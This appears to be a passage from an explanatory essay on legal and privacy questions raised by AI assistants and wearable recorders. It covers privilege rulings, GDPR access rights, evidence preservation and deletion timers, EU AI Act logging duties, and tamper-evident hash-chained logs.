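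HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) reports that Bradley Heppner used Claude to create documents after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The FBI seized about 31 of them while searching his home. Steptoe's *Public AI use not privileged* reports that his prompts included information from his lawyers and that he later gave them the results. Attorney-client privilege didn't apply because his conversations with Claude weren't confidential, and the work-product argument failed because his lawyers hadn't directed him to use Claude.

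The judge in *Heppner* applied ordinary principles to one set of facts. Some commentators concluded that any use of AI gives up legal protection, which Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) calls an overstatement. Mondaq's *AI communications are not privileged* points out that the judge didn't decide what would happen with a closed service that guarantees confidentiality. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a federal court in Michigan treated a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT material as protected work product.

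Both rulings concerned chats that someone typed on purpose. If a client leaves an assistant running in a lawyer's office, a company with no role in the case may receive a transcript of a privileged conversation. The other side could argue that the conversation was no longer confidential, and the client could reply that lawyers routinely store privileged email with cloud companies. The client's argument seems better, particularly if the company promises confidentiality, but until courts settle the question it's safer to turn the device off.

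People can also get into legal trouble by giving an assistant access to confidential papers. In a trademark case that Airbnb brought, Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, gave the AI program Codex access to a folder of the company's confidential files. He argued that he hadn't uploaded the files because they stayed on his own drive. On December 2, 2026, a Kansas magistrate judge ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to it, and that Tillman had broken a court order by not first certifying certain safeguards in writing (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). By the same logic, someone under such an order might break it by reading the papers while wearing glasses that stream images to an AI.

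### Employers, owners and recorded people

An employer that issues assistants to its staff usually controls the accounts, so it can often read the logs without going to court. European employers still need a legal basis under the GDPR and a good reason to look. An employer can ban a worker's personal device at work but has no automatic right to its recordings. A worker who signs in to a company account on a personal pendant may not know whether the employer can read the logs.

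An owner can usually read transcripts and summaries in the app. In the EU, the owner can also ask the company for a copy of the personal data it holds, and some American states have similar laws. A request is most useful for things the app doesn't show, such as stored audio, conclusions the company has drawn about the owner, and the names of other companies that received the data. But the GDPR normally gives a company a month to reply, so audio that it deletes within days may be gone before it does.

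A recorded person has the same right of access against a company that acts as a controller, but it is hard to use. They first have to know that someone recorded them and which company has the data. The log is in the owner's account, so the company may not know who else is in it. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can't identify the person asking doesn't have to provide access unless that person supplies enough information to be identified.

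A dinner guest who asks the company behind the host's AI assistant for recordings of themselves might have to give the host's name and the date and time of the dinner. The company could instead ask for a voice sample to compare with its recordings, but it would then be creating biometric data to answer a privacy request. It also has to protect the host and the other guests, so it might give the guest only their own half of a conversation.

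Asking the host is easier, but a host who kept the log for purely personal purposes probably has no GDPR duty to share it. Makers could add a button that sends everyone in a conversation the same transcript. An owner could still refuse to press it, but it would make sharing easy for the many owners who have no reason to refuse.

### Deleting early or keeping the evidence

Early deletion protects everyone an assistant records. Suppose a device captures ten conversations a day. If it deletes audio after 24 hours, a thief or police officer who gets into the account will find recordings of about ten conversations. With a 30-day limit, they will find about 300, and with a one-year limit, about 3,650. Almost none of those conversations will matter in a dispute, but people often don't know which ones will until weeks later.

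American law partly deals with this by tying the duty to keep records to the likelihood of a lawsuit. A person or company can normally delete data routinely until they have reason to expect a lawsuit, and then they must keep whatever is relevant. If they don't take reasonable steps to keep it and it can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the federal civil rules lets a judge order a remedy for any harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to assume the lost data was unfavorable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive the other side of it. Under this rule, a 24-hour limit on keeping logs looks suspicious if the owner set it the morning after an argument rather than a year earlier.

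The duty works badly for a bystander's device. Suppose Ana slips in a warehouse at 10 a.m. on Monday and breaks her wrist. Her colleague Ben is wearing his own assistant, which deletes audio after 24 hours but keeps a summary. As people gather, the supervisor says, "They told me about that leak on Friday." The assistant's summary reads, "Ana fell near the loading bay. Supervisor said a leak was reported on Friday."

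Ana learns on Wednesday that Ben's device was running, but the audio is already gone. It would have shown that the supervisor knew about the leak three days before the fall. The summary shows only that somebody reported the leak, and that report may have gone to a cleaning company that never passed it on.

If Ana later sues, her lawyer can demand the summary from Ben and question him as a witness. Ben wasn't a party to any dispute on Monday, so he probably had no duty to save the audio. Federal evidence rules normally require the original recording to prove what someone said on it, but they allow other evidence if the original is gone, unless the person offering that evidence destroyed the original in bad faith. A judge might admit the summary if Ana could show that the software was reliable enough. The supervisor could still say the summary was wrong, and nobody could check it without the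 recording.

If the employer had issued the device, it would probably have to stop the deletion that same day, because a serious fall makes a claim easy to foresee. A judge could penalize the employer if it let the 24-hour timer delete the logs.

Keeping all of Ben's audio would have helped Ana, but it would also have preserved another colleague's call to a fertility clinic, which the device picked up an hour earlier. A better design would let anyone in a conversation ask for part of the recording to be held. The 15 minutes before and after the fall would stay locked for, say, 60 days, and no one, including Ben, could play them unless he and Ana agreed or a court ordered it. The rest of Monday's audio would be deleted on schedule.

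Ana would still have to know about the device and ask within a day, while dealing with a broken wrist. Some people would misuse holds to preserve conversations that others wanted deleted. The lock and the time limit would reduce that harm, and for most people, keeping a few locked half-hours of logs is much less risky than keeping a full year of them.

### Logs of what the assistant did

A log can also be evidence about the assistant itself. Suppose an owner asks for four cartons of eggs and 40 arrive. To find out why, someone would need to know what the assistant heard, what it sent to the shopping software, what that software did and whether the owner confirmed the order. They would also need the version of the assistant that was running. Zhang and colleagues argue that what smart glasses can do depends partly on the system version, so a test of today's software may not explain last month's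 mistake.

Incomplete records are already causing problems in court. A federal judge recently held that the other side was entitled to see the AI prompts an expert witness's team used to choose which documents she reviewed, because the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of them, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). In the Airbnb case, Tillman conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report. If he had denied it, a list of the files the program opened could have settled the question.

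The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

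These rules don't apply to most personal assistants. The high-risk list covers uses such as evaluating workers and identifying people remotely by their faces, but not ordinary note-taking or shopping. People who use AI only for personal purposes also have no duties as users. A care company that used assistants to evaluate its staff would probably have to keep logs, while someone who bought the same device for their own use would not.

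Glasses that identify strangers could count as high-risk under the Act. If so, they must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched and what input led to a match. That log could help someone the glasses had misidentified, but the logging duty doesn't give that person a right to see it. The duty also covers events in the system's operation, so it doesn't require a maker to keep everything a microphone picked up.

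### Who should control the record?

The maker of an assistant has an interest in records that could show its product was at fault, and the OpenAI case has become a dispute over such records. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers suing the company, allege that it deleted or compressed billions of ChatGPT conversations and kept deleting logs after the court told it to stop. They also say it wrongly told the court that it had no efficient way to search its training data and logs. They want the judge to tell jurors that the logs include, or would have shown, substantial copying of their work.

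OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*). OpenAI also says that the Times deleted evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. Both sides are making claims in a lawsuit, and the motion doesn't establish that OpenAI did anything wrong. But even if OpenAI is right on every point, the publishers could not easily have checked this, because the company runs the systems that hold the evidence.

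A police department has a similar conflict of interest over footage of its own officers. Applying that experience to assistants is an inference, because researchers haven't tested who should hold an assistant's log. The comparison is also imperfect because an assistant may write its own log, which would make the log more like an officer's written report than like video recorded independently of the officer's account.

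Makers could reduce this problem by having separate software keep the record. In VisionClaw, for example, Gemini's instructions pass through the phone app to the agent. The app could save each instruction exactly as sent, so nobody would have to rely on the model's later description of it. The shop's order history would be a second check that neither the assistant nor its maker controls.

Giving the owner sole control of the log would create a different problem. An owner who had told the assistant to send an abusive message could delete the instruction and blame the software. It would be better for the owner and the maker each to hold something that reveals changes by the other. A standard way to do this is to give every entry a code that depends on the one before it:

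hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, and H is a function that turns any data into a short code. Finding different data that gives the same code is practically impossible. If someone alters Tuesday's entry, Tuesday's code and all later codes will no longer match. The owner, the maker or an outside body could detect the change by keeping a copy of the latest code, which reveals nothing useful about the conversations.

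The owner can still delete conversations if the chain stores a code for each one instead of its text. Each deletion then leaves a visible gap. Someone might guess a very short message from its code by trying many possibilities, so the software should mix a random number into each code and delete that number along with the text. However, the chain can't reveal an action that the assistant never logged.

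Makers can also keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. An entry showing that the assistant ordered 40 cartons of eggs at 6:02 p.m. reveals almost nothing about anyone except the owner, so keeping it for a year would do little harm. The assistant could delete the rest of that evening's kitchen audio within days, but keep the few seconds of the request with the order to show whether the owner said "four" or "forty". Those seconds might sometimes include someone else's voice.
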